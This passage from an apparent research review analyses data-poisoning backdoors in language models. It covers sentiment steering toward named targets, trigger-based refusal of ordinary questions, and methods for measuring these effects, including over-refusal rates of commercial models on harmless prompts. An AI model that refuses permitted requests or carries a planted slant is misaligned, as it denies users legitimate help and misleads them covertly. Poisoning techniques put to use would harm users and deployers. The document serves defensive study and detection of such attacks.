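The row for unrelated questions shows results for Shu and colleagues' AutoPoison method, in which the attacker adds the same instruction to randomly chosen questions. This method was much weaker on all three subjects. Most of the questions have nothing to do with Biden or OpenAI, so their answers give the model few examples of the attitude it is supposed to learn.

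A few dozen poisoned examples produced most of the effect. With 26, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%, and with 52 it reached 40%. Increasing the number to 520 added less than five percentage points, and doubling it to 1,040 added nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute this limit to the test questions, because some ask for a plain fact or a list of Biden's achievements, and a hostile reply would not answer them.

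The attack hardly affected answers on other subjects. GPT-4 rated answers to general questions at 5.0 out of 10 for the model with the anti-Biden backdoor and 5.1 for the original. On questions about Biden, however, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. The teacher model's rating fell by almost the same amount when it received the instruction openly, so the slant itself seems to lower the quality, however a model acquires it. Yan and colleagues also read some of the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources. This was the judgement of a few people who knew what to look for, so it doesn't show whether ordinary users would notice the bias.

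A model with 13 billion parameters was about as easy to turn negative as the one with 7 billion. The researchers also planted the Biden attack in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attacked model gave negative answers 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

Positive steering had less room to increase the share of positive answers about Biden and OpenAI, which was already 82.5% and 82.0% for Alpaca before any attack. The attack raised these figures to 93.0% and 97.0%. On abortion, it raised the share from 35.5% to 73.0%.

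### Why some subjects shift more than others

Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the large differences between subjects. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the pretraining data contains a great deal of text about it. The data contains less about OpenAI, a newer subject, and a few hundred examples may override a weakly formed attitude more easily.

Their own results suggest a simpler explanation. The teacher model, text-davinci-003, wrote the slanted answers. When given the instruction openly, it was most negative about OpenAI, then Biden, then abortion, and Alpaca came within five points of it on every subject. The differences therefore seem to come mainly from how negative the teacher was, not from how resistant Alpaca's earlier views were to change. Pretraining may still explain why the teacher was less negative about abortion, but so may the virtual prompt,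 which asked for a subtle change and only where appropriate.

The positive steering results also suggest that abortion is not a difficult target. Sentiment on abortion shifted by 37.5 points, more than twice as far as on either of the other subjects, because it started much lower. How far an attack can shift sentiment depends partly on the model's initial sentiment and the direction of the attack.

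Which targets are easy or hard also varies among newer models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted a liking for named figures and institutions in GPT-4.1 and several open models. A dataset favouring Ronald Reagan succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B but only 6% of the time on Gemma-4-12B. An attack's success on one model therefore does not reliably predict its success on another.

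### Insults on cue

In the sentiment part of their benchmark, Li and colleagues measured changes in tone, although they describe the goal as steering what a model writes about a specific topic. They used the same four models and five triggers as in their refusal tests. The table gives the percentage of answers that were steered when the trigger was present, and in brackets the percentage without it.

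| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 65.00 (3.39) | 74.49 (1.10) | 85.26 (4.12) | 92.30 (2.10) |
| Company phrase | 13.79 (1.67) | 81.68 (3.00) | 39.00 (6.06) | 72.73 (0.10) |
| Date phrase | 5.08 (1.69) | 13.17 (1.12) | 13.10 (2.02) | 9.28 (1.00) |
| One of the three | 18.56 (3.33) | 28.11 (3.20) | 15.30 (2.24) | 12.10 (1.15) |
| All three together | 63.33 (0.11) | 88.71 (2.11) | 91.30 (5.21) | 80.22 (1.00) |

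Sentiment steering succeeds 5% to 92% of the time when the trigger is present. Each model's average is between 33% and 57%, compared with 82% to 90% for refusal. A tone may be harder to plant than a refusal because it has no fixed wording.

The sample answers make that conclusion doubtful. Every steered example begins with the same short insult to the user. One then argues that technology has made communication worse, which is a real change of attitude. Another follows the insult with the requested web-page code for a coloured circle, but in the wrong colour. If the training answers looked like this, the target was nearly as fixed as the stock apology, and open-endedness cannot explain why the attack failed so often.

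The row for one randomly chosen cue suggests something else went wrong. On Mistral-7B, the made-up word worked 92.30% of the time when it was the only cue used in training. When training used one of the three cues at random, overall success was 12.10%. If a third of those test prompts contained the made-up word, it worked on at most about 36% of that third. The same mixture had produced refusals more than 90% of the time on that model. Li and colleagues do not explain why it was so much less effective at producing insults.

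The company phrase is the same fixed string as in the refusal tests rather than a topic. In one example, it precedes a request to add commas to a sentence, and the model replies with the insult. The figures in its row, 13.79% to 81.68%, therefore don't measure how well a topic works as a trigger or the model's attitude toward the company.

Another of Li and colleagues' tables lists success rates of 41% to 93% for "sentiment steering" by weight editing. According to the appendix, however, this experiment used a fact-checking dataset and had "Hungarian" as its target answer. The attack therefore planted a factual error, and its success rates are not evidence about tone or attitude. The table also lists success rates of 34% to 55% without the trigger, which are hard to understand if success means giving that one answer. On Llama-2-7B, one version of the attack succeeded less often with the trigger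 than without it.

### Particular words or a whole subject

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, compares particular words with whole subjects as triggers for a biased attitude.

The study assumes that the attacker builds the model and so can poison any share of the training data. The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same three subjects as Yan and colleagues, poisoning 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data. GPT-5 nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by 10. The original model scored 0.13.

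The averages in the table cover all subjects and all shares of poisoned training data. Where there are two numbers, one is for training answers that contain only the slanted text, and the other is for those where it follows a normal answer.

| Trigger and training method | Negative steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|
| Several words that must appear together | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| A word with a specially adjusted internal representation | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.12 |
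| Subject, with answers written by GPT-4 (virtual prompt injection) | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Subject, with Llama 2's own answers and ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.13, 0.14 |
| Subject, with Llama 2's own answers and preference training | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.15, 0.15 |

The paper concludes that subjects are generally better triggers than particular words for planting hostility. Most of that advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, the only method whose training answers came from GPT-4. With Llama 2's own answers and ordinary fine-tuning, the subject did no better than particular words. The paper suggests that better training data explains the strength of virtual prompt injection. If so, the comparison reflects the source of the poisoned answers more than the choice of trigger.

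Preference training had a higher average, but it could also badly damage the model's general knowledge. Its most hostile model scored 0.61 on Biden but only 21% on the MMLU knowledge test, down from 46% before the attack and below the 25% expected from random guessing. The other methods mostly stayed within a few points of the original MMLU score.

The way the training answers were written mattered most for abortion. With slanted text alone, virtual prompt injection scored between 0.20 and 0.25 there, about half its scores on Biden and OpenAI. When each training answer began with a normal reply and then turned hostile, the abortion scores rose to between 0.46 and 0.52, close to those of the other subjects. Llama 2 had the same pretraining in both cases, so pretraining cannot explain the low abortion scores with slanted text alone.

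None of the methods made the model much more positive. The best scores were 0.10, only 0.03 below the original, and preference training often made the answers more negative. Like Yan and colleagues, the paper points out that the original model was already favourable. It adds that positive answers may be harder to learn, because they were less predictable to Llama 2. For Biden, for example, the positive answers had an average perplexity of 7.24, compared with 5.39 for the negative ones.

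The newer rating scale may account for part of the failure. Any answer with no negativity scores zero, so the scores hardly separate neutral answers from glowing ones. That difference would matter to a manufacturer that wants its coffee machine praised. Yan and colleagues labelled neutral and positive answers separately and found that positive answers about abortion roughly doubled.

### When the developer does the steering

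A developer who wants to influence public opinion can train the model only on slanted answers, since there are no data curators to deceive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a related case in which someone builds a slanted model for their own use, to fill social media with its output.

A developer may be able to steer a model's sentiment with a written instruction instead of training, but how well this works depends on the model. Yan and colleagues report that an open instruction raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 21% in Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 76.5% in the stronger text-davinci-003. The latter result is slightly higher than the backdoor achieved in Alpaca. When a model follows instructions well, the main advantage of a backdoor is that it hides the steering.

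Written instructions can be discovered. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

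The February instruction is close to entity steering. Its triggers were the names of two people, the questions it affected, about who spreads misinformation, were harmless, and someone wrote it on purpose. If xAI's account is right, that person was an insider acting without the company's agreement, which is nearer to the annotator who poisons data in Yan and colleagues' scenario than to a dishonest developer. The May incident does not fit the definition, because the behaviour appeared whatever people asked about and so had no trigger.

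If either change had been in the weights, outsiders could have judged it only by the model's answers, which are weak evidence of intent. Before any attack, Alpaca was positive in 82.5% of its answers about Biden and 35.5% of its answers about abortion, a difference nobody had planted. A model that gives positive answers about its own maker may likewise have learned to do so from press releases in its training data.

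When an outsider poisons a model, investigators can compare it with a clean control. A developer's own model usually has no public version without the suspected training, and there is no neutral level of warmth to measure it against. Comparing successive versions can reveal a sudden change in attitude toward one company or politician, but not whether anyone intended it.

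## Measuring refusal

The number of refusals a researcher reports depends on what they count as a refusal. The same answers can give an attack success rate of 25% or 75% depending on the definition, and a defence can seem to work when the model has only reworded its refusals. Refusals still look easier to count than changes of attitude, because a user can usually tell at once whether the assistant has answered.

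### Four ways to recognize a refusal

The simplest method searches each response for one exact phrase, usually the stock apology from the poisoned training data. A keyword list extends the search to dozens of common phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable to". A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell refusals from answers. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that reads the question and the response, then labels the response according to written instructions.

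*Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made classifiers are trained on general data, so they may miss the way a particular application declines. For example, a shop's assistant might always decline by saying that staff in the store will be happy to advise, without using any of the usual refusal words.

Suppose four customers ask the retailer's assistant how to descale the coffee machine. The table gives four invented answers and the label each method would probably assign. The exact phrase is the apology in the first row.

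| Answer | Exact phrase | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "That machine isn't something I discuss. Please ask the manufacturer." | Answer | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I can't give the full procedure, but start by emptying and rinsing the tank." | Answer | Refusal | Refusal | Depends on its instructions |
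| "Limescale is a common worry, and the water in every home is different." | Answer | Answer | Answer | Depends on its instructions |

The refusal rate is 25% when measured by the exact phrase, 50% by the keyword list, 75% by the classifier, and 50% to 100% by the judge model. The keyword list makes two mistakes that cancel out in its total. It misses the outright refusal in the second row and counts the third answer as a refusal, even though that answer gives the customer some initial help.

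Researchers give their judge models different instructions for identifying refusals. OR-Bench, a set of harmless but risky-sounding questions, comes with a prompt that distinguishes direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest something else without answering. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses this prompt and counts both kinds of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer that offers only soft deflection as a refusal, since it gives the user nothing to act on, but treats a request for clarification as ambiguous. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, with hedged or limited help at step 2, a clear refusal at step 3, and a reply that also refuses safe neighbouring requests at step 5. A researcher who counts everything from step 2 upward will report a higher refusal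 rate than one who starts at step 3.

It makes sense to report evasive answers separately when measuring targeted refusal, because an attacker who trained the model to give a fixed apology may not have caused them.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a safety filter such as Llama Guard 3 is unsuitable for detecting unnecessary refusals because it would label them as safe. On fine-tuned Gemma models, the filter usually found fewer unnecessary refusals than a list of phrases did.

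### When the model rewords its apology

Searching for an exact phrase works for a backdoor with one fixed output, but becomes unreliable once somebody tries to remove the backdoor. A researcher showed this in early 2026 by repeating two published removal methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models had learned from poisoned Alpaca examples to give a fixed apology whenever a date phrase was present.

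One of the methods switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the apology. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researcher tested the method on 256 new prompts with the trigger. With 32 heads off, Llama 2 gave the exact apology 65.2% of the time, down from 99.6%. But a judge model labelled about 99% of the answers as refusals. In 58 of these, Llama 2 wrote the apology with "we" instead of "I".

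The other method averages the activity of those heads on prompts with the trigger and subtracts that average from the model's internal activity at one layer. On Llama 2, this brought the exact-phrase rate below 5%. But at the layer with the lowest rate, 69.5% of the answers were the same apology without its first two words.

The exact-phrase score was also misleading about which layer to intervene at. It was lowest when the researcher made the subtraction at layer 20, but at layer 11 the model gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals as at layer 20.

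The judge model could have been wrong too, so the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand. The judge and the researcher disagreed on 24 of them. On a second look, the judge had been wrong about 13 of these and the researcher about 11.

### How often the labels are right

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares two of the automatic methods, phrase matching and a trained classifier called WildGuard, with three human annotators on 450 answers from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The annotators all agreed on 401 answers. On those, WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. The answers the annotators disagreed on asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave some help.

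In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted answers into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals. Their overall agreement was high, at 95.8%, mainly because 86% of the answers were outright refusals. The evasive replies that some attackers prefer are much harder to label consistently than the fixed apology that a planted backdoor can produce.

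Keyword lists can also distort comparisons between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful. Keyword matching classed 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 7.0% of Claude Opus 5's as refusals, which made GPT-5 mini look nearly five times as likely to refuse. When Jordan counted only the answers that two judge models both labelled as refusals, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%, less than a twofold difference. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusing phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way.

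The position of a phrase in an answer also affects how reliably it indicates a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 answers that a phrase filter had flagged. All 54 answers that opened with the phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 with the phrase further in were full answers. Those four included the only flagged answers from Gemma 3 and Mistral, so the filter alone would have wrongly recorded a refusal for each model. Checking only flagged answers cannot show how many refusals the filter missed.

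Judge models have agreed fairly well with human labels in small samples. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model gave the same label as human coders to 95 of 100 answers. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found close agreement between a judge model and two reviewers on 200 cases, using the labels "helps", "deflects" and "hard refusal". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a panel of three automatic judges, which agreed with the human majority on 45 of 50 answers. In all five errors, the panel labeled an answer a refusal when most of the humans did not. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 78.6% to 95.7% for that agreement, which is wide because the sample was small.

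### How far chance can move a rate

Success rates have sampling error too. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* independent test prompts, the usual 95% range is approximately

$$
p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .
$$

Li and colleagues tested their refusal backdoors on 200 instructions. When the trigger was a made-up word, Llama-2-7B refused 94.5% of them, and the formula gives an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. When the trigger was the date phrase, the refusal rate was 54.91% on Llama-2-7B and 58.28% on Mistral-7B. The uncertainty for a rate near 55% is about 7 points, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Reducing the uncertainty at 94.5% to one point would take about 2,000 prompts.

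The formula fails when there are no refusals, because it then gives an uncertainty of zero. If a model refuses none of 200 prompts without the trigger, its true refusal rate could be as high as 1.5%, since a model with that rate would answer all 200 about one time in twenty. At that rate, an assistant that receives a million requests would refuse about 15,000 of them.

It isn't clear how many answers each of Li and colleagues' percentages is based on. If they had used one answer to each of 200 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but only two of their 20 refusal rates with the trigger are (94.50% and 91.50%). The highest rate, 98.99%, matches 98 refusals out of 99 answers, and 89.90% matches 89 out of 99. Elsewhere in the paper, one defence leaves a refusal rate of 0.03%, which would require nearly 3,000 answers even if only one was a refusal. Li and colleagues may have dropped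 some answers or averaged several runs. The large effects would remain in either case, but nobody can calculate exact margins without the counts.

When measuring refusal, one answer to each of 200 prompts tells a researcher much more than ten answers to each of 20. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and asked each one four more times. Only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares are uncertain, though. For GPT-5.6 sol, the share ranged from 1% to 29%, depending on how Jordan treated answers on which the judges disagreed.

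### How often models refuse without an attack

Any estimate of an attack's effect has to allow for over-refusal, which researchers measure with harmless prompts that look harmful. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, which a model may refuse to answer because it contains the word "kill".

Jordan's August 2026 tests included XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard (the difficult part of OR-Bench) and the newer FalseReject. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words.

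| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now so easy that it can't distinguish between these models, since a refusal rate of 0.4% is a single refusal. The models still refused many prompts in the harder collections, and the two small models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused most often.

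The figures leave out requests that a provider's filter blocked. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Adding those brings its total to 23.6% and moves it from the fewest refusals of the six models to the fourth fewest. A customer gets no answer either way, but the distinction can help an investigator because text that trips a filter raises the number of blocks, whereas a backdoor in the model raises the number of refusals that the model writes itself. Jordan separated the two using the codes that providers return with each response.

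Over-refusal may be more common in models that process speech and other sounds. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested such models on harmless audio queries that seem harmful. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average and Qwen3-Omni 48.8%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

None of these percentages predicts how often a shop's assistant will refuse, because the benchmarks consist of prompts likely to cause trouble, while most questions about kettles and toasters contain nothing that sounds dangerous. But a customer who asks how to kill mould in a water tank might get a refusal even if nobody has attacked the model. The retailer therefore needs to measure a baseline refusal rate on its own customers' questions.

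### One trigger in ten thousand requests

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives a million requests in a month, and 100 of them contain the trigger. The model refuses 99% of those 100. It also refuses 0.5% of the other requests, as it always has. The total is

$$
100\times 0.99 + 999{,}900\times 0.005 \approx 5{,}100 .
$$

The attack adds 100 refusals to the roughly 5,000 the retailer would have seen without it. This raises the overall rate only from 0.50% to 0.51%, even though almost every customer who used the trigger got a refusal. Chance alone could move the monthly total by about 140 in either direction, so the increase would not stand out.

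Refusals caused by a trigger stand out within a group of similar requests. If 1,000 of the million requests are about coffee machines, the retailer would expect about five refusals in that group. If the trigger is the name of one machine and all 100 triggered requests fall into this group, the number of refusals rises to about 104. The model refuses 99 of the 100 requests that name the machine, compared with at most one in a typical month.

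This comparison also works with an imperfect judge. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of ordinary answers as refusals, it adds nearly 10,000 false refusals to the monthly total, twice the number of real ones. Among the 1,000 requests about coffee machines, it adds only about nine, far fewer than the attack causes.

Sorting requests by subject won't work if the trigger is a made-up word that appears in questions on many subjects, such as kettles and delivery times. The retailer would have to sort requests by the unusual words in them, which produces a very large number of small groups. At a refusal rate of 0.5%, about one or two in every 100,000 groups of ten requests would contain three or more refusals by chance. The real number would be higher, because ordinary refusals cluster around words such as "kill". A working trigger would usually produce nine or ten refusals out of ten. The retailer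 can check a suspicious group by asking the same questions again without the unusual word.

### Beyond the success rate

A full report of a refusal attack gives the refusal rates with and without the trigger, for both the attacked model and a clean control. It also covers near-miss triggers, the model's ordinary ability and, if a defence was tried, whether the model gives useful answers again. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier benchmarks for concentrating on the attack success rate and neglecting performance on clean prompts and how well an attack stays hidden. This is a little harsh on BackdoorLLM, the earlier benchmark in their comparison, because Li and colleagues report success rates without the trigger in it, and perplexity after each defence.

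Each test, with or without the trigger, should start in a new conversation. Jordan asked nine models for critical opinions about institutions, which they sometimes refuse to give. Putting one harmless question and answer before the request lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points overall. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject lowered compliance on five models, by 12 to 31 points, and raised it on two. A refusal set off by the trigger might therefore affect later answers in the same conversation, and a tester who reuses conversations could attribute a later refusal to the wrong prompt.

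The clean control matters because fine-tuning can change a model even without poison. Li and colleagues list the original models for comparison, but those models had not gone through the same training on ordinary examples. In the experiment with the reworded apologies, Qwen's ordinary answers got worse during the training that planted the backdoor. The researcher blamed the quality of the training data, an explanation that a clean control could have tested.

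ELBA-Bench's false trigger rate measures how often a backdoor responds to inputs that resemble its trigger but should not set it off. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B that forced a chosen label when the model classified Twitter messages. The CBA attack succeeded 100% of the time with the real trigger and 99% of the time with a false one. BadNets succeeded 99% of the time with the real trigger and 10.5% with a false one. Both models were about 92% accurate on clean messages. Of these measures, only the false trigger rate clearly separates the two attacks. The 10.5% for BadNets may be little more than ordinary error, since both models mislabelled about 8% of clean messages.

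Liu and colleagues did not test targeted refusal, but the same measurement applies. For the coffee machine, near misses could include a misspelled name, a rival model with a similar name, and a toaster from the same manufacturer. If all of these cause refusals, the attack affects more customers and the retailer is more likely to notice.

Papers also need to state clearly which prompts a refusal rate covers. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of poisoned prompts that the model refuses. In their tests with harmful requests, however, one attacked version of Llama-2-7B has a refusal rate of 97.5% and an attack success rate of 87.0%, where success means a harmful answer. The two figures are very unlikely to describe the same prompts. The refusal rate probably refers to harmful requests without the trigger, in which case a high value is good.

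To find out whether useful answers return after a defence, someone has to judge their quality. The researcher who tested the two removal methods sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and then calculated

$$
B = 1-\frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}} .
$$

*B* is 0 if the trigger no longer affects quality and 1 if it still ruins every answer. Dividing by the expected share adjusts for a model that was never very good. At the best layer, Llama 2 gave good answers to 30.5% of the prompts with the trigger, against an expected 65.6%, so *B* was 0.54. By the exact-phrase score, the same method had removed about 95% of the backdoor. On Qwen, the exact-phrase score suggested a 75% reduction, but *B* fell only from 0.99 to 0.72.

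This test should also include prompts without the trigger. When the researcher switched off attention heads to weaken the backdoor, both models got worse at ordinary requests and began to refuse some they had previously answered.

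## Measuring a shift of sentiment

Sentiment is harder to score than refusal because it is a matter of degree. An assistant can mention a coffee machine's noisy pump in passing or dwell on it for three paragraphs, and there is no natural cutoff between a fair answer and a slanted one. An honest answer can also be negative. An accurate reply to a customer who asks why a product was recalled will make the manufacturer look bad whether or not anyone has attacked the model.

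Models also have attitudes before any attack. When Yan and colleagues tested the clean Alpaca model, it gave negative answers to 0% of the questions about Joe Biden, 35.5% of those about Donald Trump and 52.2% of those about censorship. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that unattacked models favour some politicians, countries and companies over others, and that the direction of the bias can depend on the task. Models favoured financial companies in tasks about product quality but not in tasks about violations, where they treated them unfavourably.

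### Four scoring designs

One way to measure a shift is to sort answers into positive, neutral and negative. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each answer's attitude to the named topic from −5 to +5, but kept only the sign. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses the same three labels for what unattacked models write about public figures. The share of negative answers is easy to understand, but it misses any shift that does not cross zero. In one of Yan and colleagues' published samples, about the long-term effects of abortion, the clean model's answer scored −3 and the steered model's −4, so both count as negative.

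*ToxScreen* measures its tone-steering attack with a yes-or-no test, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct judges whether an answer is strongly negative. The instructions define this as over the top or dramatically pessimistic, rather than calm or professional. The test suits an attack that plants an exaggerated tone but would miss most subtle steering. In another of Yan and colleagues' samples, the steered model lists the sources of OpenAI's training data, then adds that such data is often limited and can make models less reliable. ChatGPT scored this answer −2 and the clean model's answer 0. Because the steered answer is calm and professional, the yes-or-no test would probably not flag it.

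A numerical scale records the degree of sentiment, but the instructions for the 0-to-10 negativity rating in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* include neither the question nor the topic, so the judge cannot discount negativity aimed at something other than the topic. An answer that defends Biden by attacking his opponents could get a high score, and so could one that praises the coffee machine but insults the user. The yes-or-no test also counts tone alone, even though its judge sees the question.

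An entity-directed judge considers only the attitude to a named target. For entity steering, *ToxScreen* has a judge label each answer negative, neutral or positive toward the target, or "NA" if the answer does not discuss it. The success rate is then

$$
\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{cond}}=\frac{N_{\text{neg}}}{N_{\text{neg}}+N_{\text{neu}}+N_{\text{pos}}}.
$$

If 20 of 60 answers never mention the target and 30 of the other 40 are hostile to it, the rate is 75%. The formula leaves out the answers that never mention the target, so researchers should also report how many there are.

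The result also depends on what counts as the target. The target in *ToxScreen* is Elon Musk, and the judge's instructions include his companies, so criticism of Tesla counts as criticism of him. The paper's main text names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, but its appendix says that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the headline rates. One model may label a response neutral that the other labels negative.

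A judge also has to separate hostility from bad news. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) has its model rate a speaker's attitude to politicians and disregard the politicians' circumstances. By that rule, a report that fire has destroyed the coffee-machine maker's warehouse is neutral. But an accurate account of a recall may still count as negative, since none of these designs tests whether criticism is deserved.

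### Ten answers with unchanged labels

Suppose an attacker steers the retailer's assistant against the coffee-machine maker, and a judge rates ten invented answers from −5 to +5 for their attitude toward the company.

| Customer's question | Clean model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the basic machine good for a beginner? | +4 | +1 |
| Does it make good espresso? | +4 | +2 |
| Is it quiet enough for a small flat? | +3 | +1 |
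| Do the machines last? | +3 | +1 |
| Is customer service helpful? | +3 | +1 |
| Is the larger model worth the price? | +2 | +1 |
| Would it suit a small office? | +2 | +1 |
| Where is the company based? | 0 | 0 |
| What do owners complain about? | −1 | −3 |
| Why did the company recall a machine? | −2 | −4 |
| **Average** | **+1.8** | **+0.1** |

Each model gives seven positive answers, one neutral and two negative, so a comparison using three labels doesn't detect the attack's effect. Yet the average score has fallen by 1.7 points, and the answers have lost nearly all their favorable sentiment toward the company. The yes-or-no test would also miss this shift if the answers stayed calm.

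A scale that measures only negativity does slightly better. If it scores every positive or neutral answer as zero and doubles the size of the negative scores to fit a range of 0 to 10, the average rises from 0.6 to 1.4. It captures the change in the last two answers but doesn't capture the change in the seven recommendations that became lukewarm, which probably matters more to sales.

Labels can also exaggerate a shift. If the seven positive answers each lost another two points, the average would fall by 1.4, a smaller drop than before, but the share of negative answers would rise from 20% to 80%.

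The same problem appears in real data. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied how the wording of a question changes the political stance of ten models' answers, using three judge models and a five-point scale. Using one judge instead of the median of all three changed the estimated average shifts by a mean of only 0.09 points. But the seven open-weight models switched sides in 7.8% of question pairs according to one judge and 20.5% according to another. Small differences in where a judge places neutral barely change the average shift, but they greatly change the number of answers counted as crossing neutral.

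### What to compare the score with

Testers first need the clean model's answers to the same questions for comparison. Yan and colleagues also attacked a version of Alpaca trained with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power. The attacked model gave negative answers about abortion 16.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the clean version, and chance alone could explain the difference.

The controls for entity steering in *ToxScreen* trained on normal examples about subjects other than Musk, the target, whereas Yan and colleagues' clean control included normal answers about its target. The *ToxScreen* controls therefore cannot show whether extra training on questions about Musk would change the model's attitude even without hostile answers.

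The prompts for the two models must also be worded the same way. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that replacing politically loaded terms with the other side's terms moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the assumptions in the question moved them by 1.14. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative shifted the stance by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. A tester who phrases questions differently for the two models, or gives them different information about the user, could mistake the resulting difference in sentiment for an attack.

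Contrast topics show whether the attack affects only its target. For each target, Yan and colleagues chose nine related topics and asked 200 questions of the same kinds about each. The table shows the most closely related topic for each target, with the percentage of negative answers before and after poisoning.

| Target | Before → after | Contrast topic | Before → after | Difference between the two rises |
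|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 → 44.5 | Kamala Harris | 0.0 → 1.5 | 43.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 → 72.0 | DeepMind | 6.2 → 11.5 | 60.7 |
| Abortion | 10.0 → 32.0 | Euthanasia | 7.3 → 10.2 | 19.1 |

If the poison had made Alpaca more negative in general, the contrast topics would have shifted too. The last column subtracts any such shift. The rise for DeepMind is about as large as chance could produce with 200 questions, but Yan and colleagues report that closely related topics tended to shift slightly more. For the coffee machine, a comparable machine from a rival would be a good contrast topic, and a toaster from the same maker would show whether the hostility extends to the whole brand.

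Anthropic tests its models for political bias with a related method, "Paired Prompts", which compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. This can reveal uneven treatment without a clean model for comparison, but it cannot show whether someone planted it.

An open instruction to be negative provides a yardstick for the size of an attack. Measured against Alpaca's own response to that instruction, the Biden attack looks four times as strong (44.5% negative answers against 11%), but Alpaca followed such instructions poorly. The teacher model, text-davinci-003, is a fairer yardstick. Let *C* and *A* be the shares of negative answers from the clean and attacked Alpaca, and *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> the teacher's shares without and with the instruction. Then

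$$
R=\frac{A-C}{T_1-T_0}
$$

is 1.02 for Biden, 0.92 for OpenAI and 0.98 for abortion. A value of 1 means that the attack changed Alpaca as much as the instruction changed the teacher.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the teacher's answers have little room to change. An instruction to be positive about OpenAI raised the teacher's positive answers by only 6 points, from 91.5% to 97.5%, so the attack's 15-point gain in Alpaca gives a ratio of 2.5. If the model under test follows instructions well, a tester can give the instruction to its clean version instead of the teacher.

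### Why steered answers get lower marks

GPT-4's quality ratings fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10 with the Biden attack, and they also fell for the other two subjects. The table compares the fall in quality with the rise in negative answers.

| | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in negative answers after poisoning (percentage points) | 44.5 | 66.0 | 22.0 |
| Fall in quality after poisoning | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
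| Fall in the teacher's quality when told to be negative | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The fall in quality is roughly proportional to the rise in negative answers. If the whole fall came from answers that turned negative, each of those answers lost about four points. The teacher's marks fell by similar amounts on all three subjects. Positive steering also lowered the marks, by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

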